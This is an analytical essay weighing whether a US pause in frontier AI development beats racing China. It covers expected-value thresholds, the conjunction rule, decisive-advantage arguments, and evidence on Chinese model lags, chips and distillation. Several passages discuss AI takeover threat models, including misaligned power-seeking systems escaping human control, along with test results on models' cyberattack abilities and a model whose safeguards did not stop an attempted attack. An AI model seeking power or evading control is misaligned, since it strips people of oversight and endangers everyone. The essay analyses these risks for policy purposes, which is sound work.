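Security language can also support restraint. Des Browne (2026), a former British defense secretary, calls uncontrollable AI a security problem that no country can solve alone. He argues that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that could strip all states of their sovereignty and end humanity. Browne declares a threat to survival as much as Aschenbrenner does, and the prohibition on superintelligence that this would permit is just as exceptional. But Browne is talking about everyone's survival, so his language raises C, whereas Aschenbrenner's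 raises W.

### Why the shared danger tends to lose

Scholars use the term *macrosecuritization* for presenting a threat as a danger to a group much larger than a nation, up to all of humanity. Such attempts often fail. According to *Against Aschenbrenner*, the political scientist Nathan Sears argued in 2023 that governments repeatedly left existential threats in place during the twentieth century because appeals to national security prevailed over appeals to the security of humanity.

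In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), Matthew Rendall builds on Sears's work to explain why nuclear weapons were adopted and are still with us. He outlines his explanation in a forum post, *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity. Leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control of atomic energy, and some wanted a world government. But President Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognized the danger, governments had built their defenses around the weapons, and giving them up had become difficult and disruptive.

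Rendall also argues that nuclear weapons seem to make major war rarer but far more destructive when it does come. In any given year deterrence will probably hold. The people alive now and their leaders get most of the benefit, while most of the expected harm falls on other countries, other species and later generations. Relying on the weapons could therefore be a good gamble for each generation but a terrible one for all of them together.

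In the model, a government that counts only its own citizens over the next ten years gets a much smaller C than someone who counts everyone who might ever live. W shrinks much less, because the benefits of winning go to the government and its citizens.

Better rhetoric might not fix this. Rendall cites surveys in which many Americans and Russians thought there was a sizable chance that nuclear war would kill them, yet most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. In 1986, Howard Schuman and his colleagues studied such answers and found that people saw nuclear war as a worry for the distant future and thought they could do nothing about it. They already accepted that the threat was real but lacked a reason to act on it now.

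Rendall says only that the argument may apply to AI. Deterrence can fail in any year that countries rely on it, whereas many people think the danger from superintelligence would pass once somebody learned to control it. He is not sure, because control might take a long time to achieve and might not last. He borrows an image from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, in which AI companies are climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, except for the top one, which explodes and kills everybody, and nobody knows which rung that is. Climbing one more can always seem worthwhile, particularly to a country that thinks its rival is already on the next rung.

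### "Better dead than Red"

Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red," which implied that losing to the Soviet Union would be worse than risking nuclear war. They expect that similar reasoning could lead officials in an AI race to accept a 10 percent or greater risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind. The paper uses the term "global Russian roulette" for several powers taking this risk at once.

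They contrast this with a decision made before the first atomic test. Some physicists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer asked Arthur Compton, another leader of the project, how much risk would be acceptable, and Compton answered three in a million. Calculations put the risk lower than that, and the test went ahead. Compton explained in his memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), that he thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending the human race.

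W and C together tell us how much risk a person would take. Suppose someone can either come second safely for certain, or take a gamble that ends in a safe win or a catastrophe. They should accept the gamble as long as the chance of catastrophe is below

W / (1 + C)

With the numbers above, an American should prefer a pause at q = 0.5 if this limit is below about 11 percent, and at q = 0.6 if it is below about 3 percent. The officials Hendrycks and colleagues imagine have limits near or above 11 percent. Compton's limit is far below both figures and implies a C of about 333,000 when W is 1. But even someone with Compton's values should oppose the pause at q = 0.7, because it would then increase the risk he cared about.

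Taken literally, the slogan does not fit on the scale. If W cannot go above 1 and C cannot go below 0, the worst possible second place is only as bad as the mildest possible catastrophe. Someone who thinks second place and catastrophe are equally bad cares only about the chance of a good outcome. At q = 0.5, they should reject a pause until the risk from continuing reaches about 41 percent, twice the risk that the example gives to a Chinese system.

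There was a better reason to talk like this in the Cold War. A government that convinced Moscow it would rather die than surrender made a Soviet attack less attractive, so the threat could reduce the danger. Nothing Americans are willing to risk will deter an AI system that has escaped human control. The dead would also include the Chinese and many people in countries that had no part in the race.

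Hendrycks and colleagues predict this attitude but do not recommend it. They want officials to stay close to Compton's limit. They also reject the government superintelligence project, because satellites could easily observe the compound and China would not wait for it to succeed. But they think a voluntary pause would fail too. Militaries want the dangerous capabilities that would trigger it, and without a way to check compliance, each side would suspect the other of working in secret. So they share some of the alarm about C and still expect q to be high. They propose that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project aimed at dominance.

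### Race and civilization

Kerry McInerney argues in *Yellow Techno-Peril* (*Big Data & Society*) that talk of an AI arms race also depends on older ideas about Asian people. One is the "clash of civilizations," the idea that the West and the East are separate cultures with opposed interests. McInerney thinks this view rules out cooperation before anyone has tried it. Another is the "Yellow Peril," the old European and American fear that China would overrun or control the West. A third, techno-Orientalism, imagines East Asia as technologically advanced and less human. McInerney recommends ways for journalists, media organizations and policymakers to avoid such language.

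If this is right, some people set W high without having reasons for it. A person who sees two civilizations locked in a struggle will count any Chinese gain as a Western loss, whether or not it harms anyone. But explaining where a fear came from does not show that it is mistaken. A useful test is to imagine that China had the same companies and chips but also free elections and independent courts. Someone who would then worry much less is responding to the form of government, while someone who would worry just as much may be responding to something else, which could still be ordinary concern about a powerful rival.

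The most careful arguments for fearing a Chinese lead would pass this test. Dario Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), for example, says that the Chinese people themselves are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression and have no say in what their government does.

### The case for a high W

The main reason to put W near 1 is that a Chinese victory might be permanent. Dictatorships have usually needed many people to watch, arrest and if necessary shoot their opponents, and those people sometimes refuse. A government with superintelligent systems might not need them. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner concluded that if China reached superintelligence first, the result could be a stable, worldwide totalitarian regime. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose his strategy, call the fear of lasting totalitarian rule reasonable, given what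 superintelligence could do to coerce and manipulate people.

According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei predicts in an essay that AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years if progress continues at its present rate. In his scenario, a government that controls such systems could run millions of armed drones, read all electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with it. It could also shape each citizen's opinions through a personal AI companion and get better strategic advice than any human could give. He doubts that nuclear weapons would protect other countries, because powerful AI might find their submarines or interfere with the satellites that warn of an attack. He thinks the Chinese Communist Party is the most likely to bring this about, because it has advanced AI, an autocratic government and a working surveillance state.

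Amodei's company, Anthropic, gives more immediate reasons in *2028* (2026). It points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies use facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications against ethnic minorities, and to the export of such tools to other autocracies. It also discusses Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April 2026, which can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had repaired the weaknesses.

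In *AI Race*, a ChinaTalk newsletter article answering the 2023 pause letter, Prasad and Welch argue that even a temporary Chinese lead would be dangerous. They distinguish a definite race, such as a marathon, from an indefinite one, such as the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. An indefinite race has no finish line and either side can recover from a defeat, but falling behind at any moment can invite an attack. If China drew level with the United States and did not expect this to last, Xi Jinping might decide that this was his only chance to take Taiwan. They call this "temporal claustrophobia" and cite Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941. They also expect that whoever first develops AI capable of transforming the economy could become much richer than its rivals. Economic size largely decided the Second World War; America's car industry,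 for example, helped produce tanks and planes.

These reasons are serious, but they support different values of W. The permanent regime that Aschenbrenner fears would put it at or near 1. A war over Taiwan would be a disaster, but the United States could lose it and recover. Prasad and Welch's own definition of an indefinite race implies that losses are reversible. Anthropic, like Helen Toner, objects to the word "race" because the competition has no finish line. So several of those who argue for staying ahead seem committed to a W below 1, unless they think that a lead would at some point become impossible to close. Prasad and Welch also allow an exception to their conclusion if concerns about existential safety become overwhelming, which means that a big enough C would change their minds.

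Temporal claustrophobia could also affect China if the United States pulled ahead. Japan attacked in 1941 because its leaders expected their position to worsen. A Chinese government that expected America to gain a decisive strategic advantage within two years might feel the same pressure, and a longer American lead would increase it.

W should also include only the harms that an American win would prevent. If China comes second but still builds very powerful AI, its government can use it to repress Chinese citizens just as thoroughly. Amodei acknowledges that even with a balance of power, the world might divide into blocs, some of them autocracies that their own people could never overthrow. He proposes denying China the chips so that it falls years behind. Someone who does not expect that to work should leave most of the repression inside China out of W, because racing would not stop it.

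### If the winner is dangerous at home

The model assigns a value of 1 to a safe American win, which assumes that Americans would certainly like the result. But the tools that make a Chinese victory frightening would work in any country. Rendall and colleagues reply to Aschenbrenner that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home.

Amodei agrees that this is a danger. His January essay ranks the democracies that lead in AI second among the actors he worries about, after the Chinese Communist Party, and also lists AI companies. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* warned of a "surprise seizure of power." An automated drone army might obey an unlawful order that human soldiers may refuse. Software could also work out the most private details of every citizen's life from information already available, a possibility that existing civil liberties law does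 not anticipate.

Suppose that after a safe American win there is a one-in-five chance that somebody uses the technology to end American democracy, and that this would be as bad for Americans as a Chinese victory. With W at 1 and q at 0.5, a pause is then better if C exceeds about 2.8, instead of 8.2. This assumes that a pause, if it holds, completely removes the danger at home. If the same one-in-five chance returns after the pause, the threshold is about 6.6.

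Defenders of racing can answer that one in five is far too high, because an American who tried to seize power would have to get past Congress, the courts, the states and the next election. In China, one party already holds power and faces none of these checks. This is a good reason to prefer an American winner, but it depends on those institutions still being able to restrain a government that no longer needs many people to carry out its orders. Amodei notes in his January essay that some democratic safeguards are already eroding.

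He therefore wants new laws, including a requirement that autonomous weapons respond to court orders and legislation. He says Congress can take several years to act, while AI powerful enough to make such laws necessary may be only a year or two away, so the United States could win the race before it has the laws that would make winning safe for Americans.

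## The chain of claims inside "China will"

Anyone who puts a number on q or W has usually settled several questions at once. The forum user DMMF kept hearing that if we don't build AGI then China will, "which is an even worse possible world." That sentence joins a forecast to a value judgment, and each half contains further claims. Written out in full, they are:

1. China keeps developing more capable AI while the United States pauses.
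2. Chinese developers are able to reach the dangerous level.
3. They reach it before the pause ends.
4. The resulting lead gives China a decisive strategic advantage.
5. China uses that advantage to dominate other countries.
6. Nothing short of racing would have prevented this.

The claims about China's effort, ability and timing make up q, and those about decisive advantage and domination make up most of W. The claim that only racing would help can affect either number, because an agreement that kept China from building the system would lower q, while defenses that let other countries withstand a Chinese lead would lower W.

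Not everyone who uses the argument needs all six claims. Someone who mainly fears that a careless Chinese laboratory will lose control of its system does not need the claims about advantage and domination, because an uncontrolled system would be just as deadly even if it gave Beijing no power over anyone.

Other people do need them but often skip them. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's warning that a lead would let Chinese projects "militarily dominate democracies," and calls the argument an "incomplete link chain," a term from competitive debating. Bauschard asks what the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. One country might have the best model while the other has more factories and drones that use AI. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, so he mostly disputes W.

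### The conjunction rule

The probability that two claims are both true is never higher than the probability of either one. This is the *conjunction rule*. The probability of a whole chain is the probability of the first claim, times the probability of the second if the first is true, times the probability of the third if the first two are true, and so on.

Suppose someone gives each of the six claims a probability of 0.8, assuming the earlier ones are true. The probability that all six are true is then 0.8⁶, or about 0.26, so this person should bet against the conclusion even though they find every step likely. For the whole chain to be more likely than not, each step would need a probability of about 0.89.

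The claims about effort, ability and timing give a q of about 0.51, not 0.26. That is below the break-even point of two-thirds for the risks used earlier, so a pause would lower the risk of catastrophe. Each of the three claims would need a probability of about 0.87 for q to reach the break-even point.

People often break the conjunction rule when a story supplies a plausible cause. In a study published in 1983, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations during 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend relations. Both groups used a nine-point scale from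 less than 0.01 percent to 50 percent or more.

The geometric mean (an average less distorted by a few very high answers) was 0.14 percent for the break alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and the break. The break happens whenever both events happen, so the second figure should not have been higher, but it was more than three times as high. Students in Canada made a similar mistake about a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. They estimated a 2.2 percent chance of such a flood anywhere in North America and a 3.1 percent chance of one caused by an earthquake in California.

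Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it more natural to judge how likely a break would be *after* an invasion than to judge the two together. That higher figure raises their estimate of both happening.

No forecaster saw both versions, so nobody contradicted themselves outright. Perhaps the mention of Poland reminded one group of a real danger that the other had overlooked, in which case 0.14 percent was too low. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that something is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities. A detailed story of Chinese victory can therefore be a good reason to take the possibility seriously, even though it is a bad way to estimate how likely that is.

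Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Burdensome Details* warns that people may accept many unsupported claims if a few strong-sounding ones are at the center. In the "China will" argument, the strong claim is that China is a capable rival with a large AI industry. Hardly anyone denies this, but it is weak evidence about whether a lead would be decisive.

### From a lead to domination

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage at all. They picture AI progress as a series of numbered levels. People who want to race seem to assume that at some level, a system can overpower everyone who is one level below. But perhaps a country at level 30 could dominate one at level 15 and not one at level 29. Being first would then matter much less than being far ahead, and they give several reasons to think that staying far ahead is hard:

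- **Catching up.** If each further advance takes more computing power and data than the last, followers have an easier job than the leader. They can also train their own models on the outputs of the leader's.
- **Theft.** On a common five-level scale of security, observers generally put AI companies at level two or three. Only level five would stop a well-resourced state that made stealing a model a top priority.
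- **Sabotage.** A country that is about to fall under a rival's power has a strong reason to attack the rival's data centers, with software or with missiles.
- **Loss of control.** A state has a decisive advantage only if it controls its own AI, and the faster it moves, the more likely it is to lose that control.

They don't call any of this conclusive. In their illustrative payoffs, it makes racing against a country that holds back worth 3 instead of 4, the same as each country gets if neither races.

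They had mainly an American lead in mind, but China would face the same obstacles. An American pause would weaken one of them, since the United States could not catch up until it ended the pause.

If catching up is easy, that also strengthens one half of the argument and weakens the other. If China can copy or steal American models, it is more likely to finish during a pause, which raises q. But if followers can generally copy leaders, coming second does less harm, which lowers W. Someone who puts both numbers near 1 has to explain why China could close a gap and the United States could not. One explanation, implied by the dominance doctrine, is that catching up becomes impossible only once AI begins to improve itself.

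*Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, by Mateusz at the research group Convergence Analysis, separates two questions that people tend to conflate: whether AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive advantage, and whether a country could build such AI soon enough to justify the effort. Mateusz doubts that a country could, partly because being much stronger has often not been enough. The United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but failed to get the governments it wanted. The few people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, have Stone Age tools and have driven off every attempt to make contact.

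The island is a poor comparison, as Mateusz partly concedes, because outsiders have little to gain there. All of these cases also concern what a country can achieve within its own moral limits. A government that accepted far more deaths could achieve more, and might get its way by threatening to destroy a country it could never occupy.

Mateusz also asks what a country would do with a lead that was large but not decisive. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1950s or North Korea in the early 2000s to stop them from building up nuclear forces. A cyberattack might do less damage, but Stuxnet, the malicious software used against Iran's nuclear program, took years to prepare, and China would be a much harder target. This is a good objection to an American plan to win the race and then hold China back, but weaker evidence about what China would do, since we can infer little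 about Beijing's intentions from past American restraint.

Nuclear weapons are probably the largest obstacle for either country. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that a state can keep its nuclear command systems disconnected from outside networks, and that an attempt to disable every launcher would probably miss some, so dozens of warheads might survive. The political scientist James Fearon, cited by Rendall and colleagues, also thinks countermeasures could defeat such attacks, even if a superintelligence planned them. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone can know this. They compare people speculating about how a superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

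Delaney also distinguishes a decisive advantage, which lets a country get what it wants, from an overwhelming one, which lets it do so with almost no losses. A country with only a decisive advantage might still decide that subduing a nuclear rival was not worth the losses.

### If months are enough

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the main reply in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He uses the example of the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal speed, a lead of two or three years would be equivalent to a lead of 20 or 30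 years.

He adds that in a rapid *intelligence explosion*, the usual name for the feedback loop in the dominance doctrine, "a lead of mere months could be decisive." This would require much faster progress. At ten times the normal pace, a three-month lead is worth two and a half years, a gap armies have often coped with. For three months to be worth 25 years, progress would have to run at a hundred times the normal pace. Aschenbrenner could answer that years are the wrong measure, because the side months ahead might have superhuman hackers able to shut down the other side's forces, while the other side had only human-level hackers.

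A very fast explosion would also weaken the point about theft. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argued that spies and leakers work at human speed, so secrets would not leak a hundred times faster if a country advanced a hundred times faster than normal. But one stolen copy of a system that does AI research could let the thief start an explosion too, as Aschenbrenner warns.

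This reply has become harder to dismiss since he wrote. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. Amodei takes this as a reason to slow down.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that their point about loss of control also applies to an intelligence explosion. A fast explosion would therefore raise W, but it would also raise the risk of catastrophe, including from an American system.

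A lead could also become permanent more slowly. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, models a leader and a follower with gaps in technology, in how widely they use AI, and in hardware. Across thousands of simulations with different assumptions, the follower sometimes catches up, and sometimes a modest lead grows into extreme dominance. An intelligence explosion is enough to produce dominance but is not necessary, because the leader can also extend its lead by learning from wide use of its systems or investing its profits in more hardware. In a newsletter article on the study, Sytsma adds that a follower with equally good models may still lack the infrastructure to use them as widely.

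The study assumes that nobody loses control of AI and that AGI can fully replace human labor, so it supports the claim about advantage only if the greatest danger, loss of control, has been avoided. It also finds that a follower can do most to prevent dominance while the gap is small, which favors short pauses over long ones. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether the leading country could gain a decisive advantage through economic growth alone, without acting aggressively. If it could, doubts about China's willingness to attack would be less reassuring.

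### Where the criticism can go wrong

Multiplying the probabilities of several claims can understate the chance that all of them are true if the claims tend to be true or false together. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that AI works roughly as the dominance doctrine says, in which case each of the six claims has a probability of 0.95. Otherwise, each has a probability of 0.2. Each claim's overall probability is still 0.8, but the chance that all six are true is about 0.59, more than twice the 0.26 we would get by treating them as independent.

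The earlier calculation avoided this mistake by assuming at each step that the previous claims were true. Delaney does the same with a different chain, in which China expects an American superintelligence to disempower it (about 70 percent), sabotages American AI projects (about 60 percent), and makes the United States back down (about 60 percent). Multiplied together, these give about 25 percent. Delaney calls the steps "largely independent," but notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. The multiplication is still valid because each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Critics of the race should check that their own figures make the same assumption, since people asked about a single claim may not think to assume the others.

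W also stays above 0 if a lead doesn't bring domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that without a decisive advantage, losing the race "loses much of its anticipated horror," because the winner cannot dominate everyone else and others may catch up. Losing could still matter, though. Anthropic wants democracies to lead partly so that they can shape the rules and norms for AI, and Prasad and Welch think that even a brief gap can do lasting harm.

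Suppose a Chinese lead ends in domination with probability 0.64 (two steps, each with probability 0.8) and any other safe second place counts as a loss of 0.3. W is then about 0.75. With q at 0.51 and the other numbers used earlier, a pause is better only if C exceeds about 6.7. If domination were impossible, W would be 0.3 and the threshold would fall to about 2.1. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is only twice as bad as a safe win is good (C = 2) could therefore reject every claim about domination and still oppose the pause.

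The case that AI will take over also depends on a chain of claims. Somebody has to build a superintelligence, it has to have goals its makers did not intend, they have to miss this until it is too late, the system has to seek power, and everyone has to fail to stop it. Rendall and colleagues argue for steps much like these and say that none of their scenarios is a foregone conclusion. If each of the five steps has a probability of 0.8, the probability of all five is about 0.33. The 15 percent risk used earlier for a corresponds to a probability of about 0.68 for each step. A critic who multiplies the probabilities of the claims about China but treats takeover as a single event is applying the rule to only one side.

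Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have a partial defense, because they list several separate routes to catastrophe. AI with the wrong goals could take over, or someone could misuse obedient AI. A country could start a war to stop a rival from getting AGI. Repeated disruptions could make societies collapse, or people could gradually hand over power to AI. Each added route raises the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe. Five independent routes with a 10 percent chance each give a combined chance of about 41 percent. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios lead people to underrate outcomes that can come about in many individually unlikely ways.

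But these routes to catastrophe are not fully independent, since they all require AI to become much more capable. Each also depends on its own chain of claims. Defenders of racing can likewise list several ways a Chinese lead could do harm. It could become decisive through an intelligence explosion, wide use or reinvested profits, and even a lead that isn't decisive could encourage a war over Taiwan or a cyberattack on American infrastructure. Each addition raises W, just as another route to catastrophe raises a.

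## How close Chinese developers are to the frontier

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one index of general capability. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. These figures end in early 2026.

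The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the frontier. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a shorter gap in hacking. On the institute's 70 tests of narrow cyber skills, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, that gap had been six to ten months. Both Chinese models are *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download them, whereas developers keep closed models on their own computers.

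In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which it said was comparable to the best American models (Council on Foreign Relations, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, 2026). Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026). But K3 was well behind the top American models at hacking in a joint British and American test (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The testers gave each model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and asked it to turn them into working attacks. K3 scored 32 percent, while the top American models averaged 76 percent (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). K3 never produced the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The best American models produced one for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

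K3 was still capable enough to be dangerous. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attack. The danger depends on what a model can do, so a Chinese model can be dangerous even if it is far behind the leader.

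Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better on a broader measure in October. The company Artificial Analysis combines ten tests, including coding, scientific problems and office work, into a single score. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives the model 55. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) lists the scores at the time as 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 each for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. In December, however, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put K3.1 Pro at 46 or 47 on the same index, 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models. Because K3.1 Pro's own score differs between these sources, we can't tell how much of the wider gap came from better American models.

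A gap in points is also hard to convert into a lead in months. The Stanford AI Index found in April that the top American and Chinese models were only 2.7 percent apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). That gap could represent a few weeks of progress or most of a year.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that even the lag in months depends on how it is defined, because companies release models at intervals and two models rarely have the same score. Suppose American models score 53 in January and 58 in May, and a Chinese model scores 55 in July. The Chinese model is six months behind the January model, which it beats, and two months behind the May model, which it has not yet matched. A straight line drawn through the American scores gives a lag of a little over four months.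 All three answers are defensible, so reported lags of four months and six months may describe the same models.

These tests also leave out most unreleased models. American companies have stronger systems than the ones they sell, and some, like Anthropic's Mythos Preview, reach only a few customers. Chinese companies hold models back for a time too. If American companies finish their models three months before release and Chinese companies one month before, a six-month gap between releases means an eight-month gap between finished models.

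### Chips, electricity and talent

The American lead is much larger in computing power. Parrack (2026) puts it at about nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a report from the research organization Forethought. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax combined.

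Scott Alexander wrote in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) that Chinese companies had trained their best-known models mainly on American chips, some stockpiled before the export controls and others smuggled through countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. China is trying to make its own advanced chips but, he says, expects to need about ten years to catch up. He cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 without smuggling, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. PBS News reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, that he now believes people are smuggling computers containing the company's chips.

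Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad without importing them. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, cites reporting by The Information that Nvidia chips in other countries were crucial to developing Moonshot's Kimi K3. A US rule that took effect on November 19 is meant to close this route. It requires a license to supply American chips to any foreign data center that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) quotes people familiar with the matter as saying that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major models and expects this to become a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

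The US government has loosened the controls as well as tightened them. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Earlier that year, Alexander had warned that large direct sales of advanced chips would shrink the American lead in computing power to about two to one.

China does better on the other inputs. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so if it has enough chips, it can more easily run large data centers or make up for less efficient chips by running more of them. Chinese companies also have plenty of skilled researchers. Moonshot attributes K3's improvement to its own design work, including a new training method and changes to the model's attention mechanism.

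### What safety rules would cost

Alexander uses the lead in computing power to estimate how much American safety rules would help China. The main bills he considers would require the largest companies to publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help someone build biological weapons or attack infrastructure. He estimates that, of two nonprofits that do similar tests, METR spends about $5 million a year and Apollo Research about $15 million. He allows $25 million for a large company, which would add at most 0.1% to the cost of a training run of at least $25 billion.

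People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1 percent. He adds another 1 percent for rules that safety advocates might seek next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. If training costs rise by 2 percent, a company that could have trained a model ten times the size of China's best can train one about 9.8 times as large. Selling China advanced chips could cut the same lead from ten times to two, yet some people who oppose safety rules because of China support the sales.

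He concedes that his figure could be too low by a factor of ten, and that many such rules together might matter in a close race. But some of the rules could help the United States stay ahead. Chips that report their location are harder to smuggle, and data centers secure enough to contain an AI system are harder for spies to break into.

This is a strong reply to people who say "China will" about a testing requirement, but it doesn't answer people who say it about a full pause. Alexander treats a full pause separately and notes that most of its advocates want China to pause too. If the United States paused alone, its companies would still have their chips but could not use them to train better models, so the size of the American lead would depend on what China could do with its own chips.

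### If there were nothing new to copy

A seven-month gap shows how quickly China follows American companies while they keep advancing, but not how quickly it would advance if they stopped. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore ask what would happen to the gap if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from China's own chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, copied outputs, spying and the use of American models in research.

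Some evidence suggests that the American part is large. Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years, but the measured lead is only four to eight months. He doubts that Chinese efficiency explains the difference, because he finds that Chinese models use computing power no better than American ones, and he says that most advances in one country quickly spread to the other. His conversion may be wrong, though. American companies also divide their chips among themselves and use many of them to serve customers, so no single training run gets the full advantage.

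The effect on a pause is easy to calculate. Let g be the gap in months, and let d be how many more months of work, at the usual American pace, would take today's best American model to the dangerous level. Let r be China's speed on its own, as a fraction of that pace. If China can catch up with the paused American frontier in g months and must then go on alone, it reaches the dangerous level after

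g + d/r

months. The United States needs d months after it restarts, so it still finishes first if the pause is shorter than g + d/r − d.

The table uses Epoch AI's average of seven months for g and an invented 12 months for d.

| China's speed on its own (r) | China reaches the dangerous level after | Longest pause that keeps the United States first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 months | 7 months |
| 1/2 | 31 months | 19 months |
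| 1/3 | 43 months | 31 months |

If China advances just as fast without anyone to follow (r = 1), the United States can pause only for as long as its lead before China catches up. If China advances at half that speed, the United States can pause for more than a year and a half.

The United States can also lose first place because of a pause even if China does not finish during it. If China works at half speed during a two-year pause, it finishes seven months after the pause ends, while the United States needs 12 months. The continuation probability, q, covers only what China builds during the pause, so it excludes this outcome.

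### Distillation, publication and theft

How much an American pause would slow China depends on what Chinese developers now get from American companies. The most disputed source of help is *distillation*, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to answer the same way. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Osmonbekov's *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap* (2026) reports that by September 2026 federal agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts told Fortune that this was not the only explanation for their progress.

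The best evidence that distillation matters is a delay at Z.ai, which planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 and missed the date. One anonymous person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that better American safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, and that the new chip rule could delay the model into 2027. Z.ai did not immediately comment. The company did release GLM-5.4 that month, a smaller model that it says performs as well as models about three or four times its size.

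*国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese site ifeng, offers Kimi K3.1 Pro as a counterexample. Moonshot released the model after American companies had strengthened their defenses, and it scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a difficult coding test. This shows that Chinese progress doesn't depend entirely on fresh outputs from American models. But Moonshot could have collected useful data before the defenses improved, so the result doesn't show how far the company would get after several years without such data.

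*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) gives a more general reason to doubt that distillation is essential. Developers mostly use distilled answers to give a model a good start. The larger gains come afterward from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever worked. Beren, who works at the AI company Zyphra, says that Chinese companies could instead pay experts in China to write the starting data, and that they probably prefer distillation because it is cheaper.

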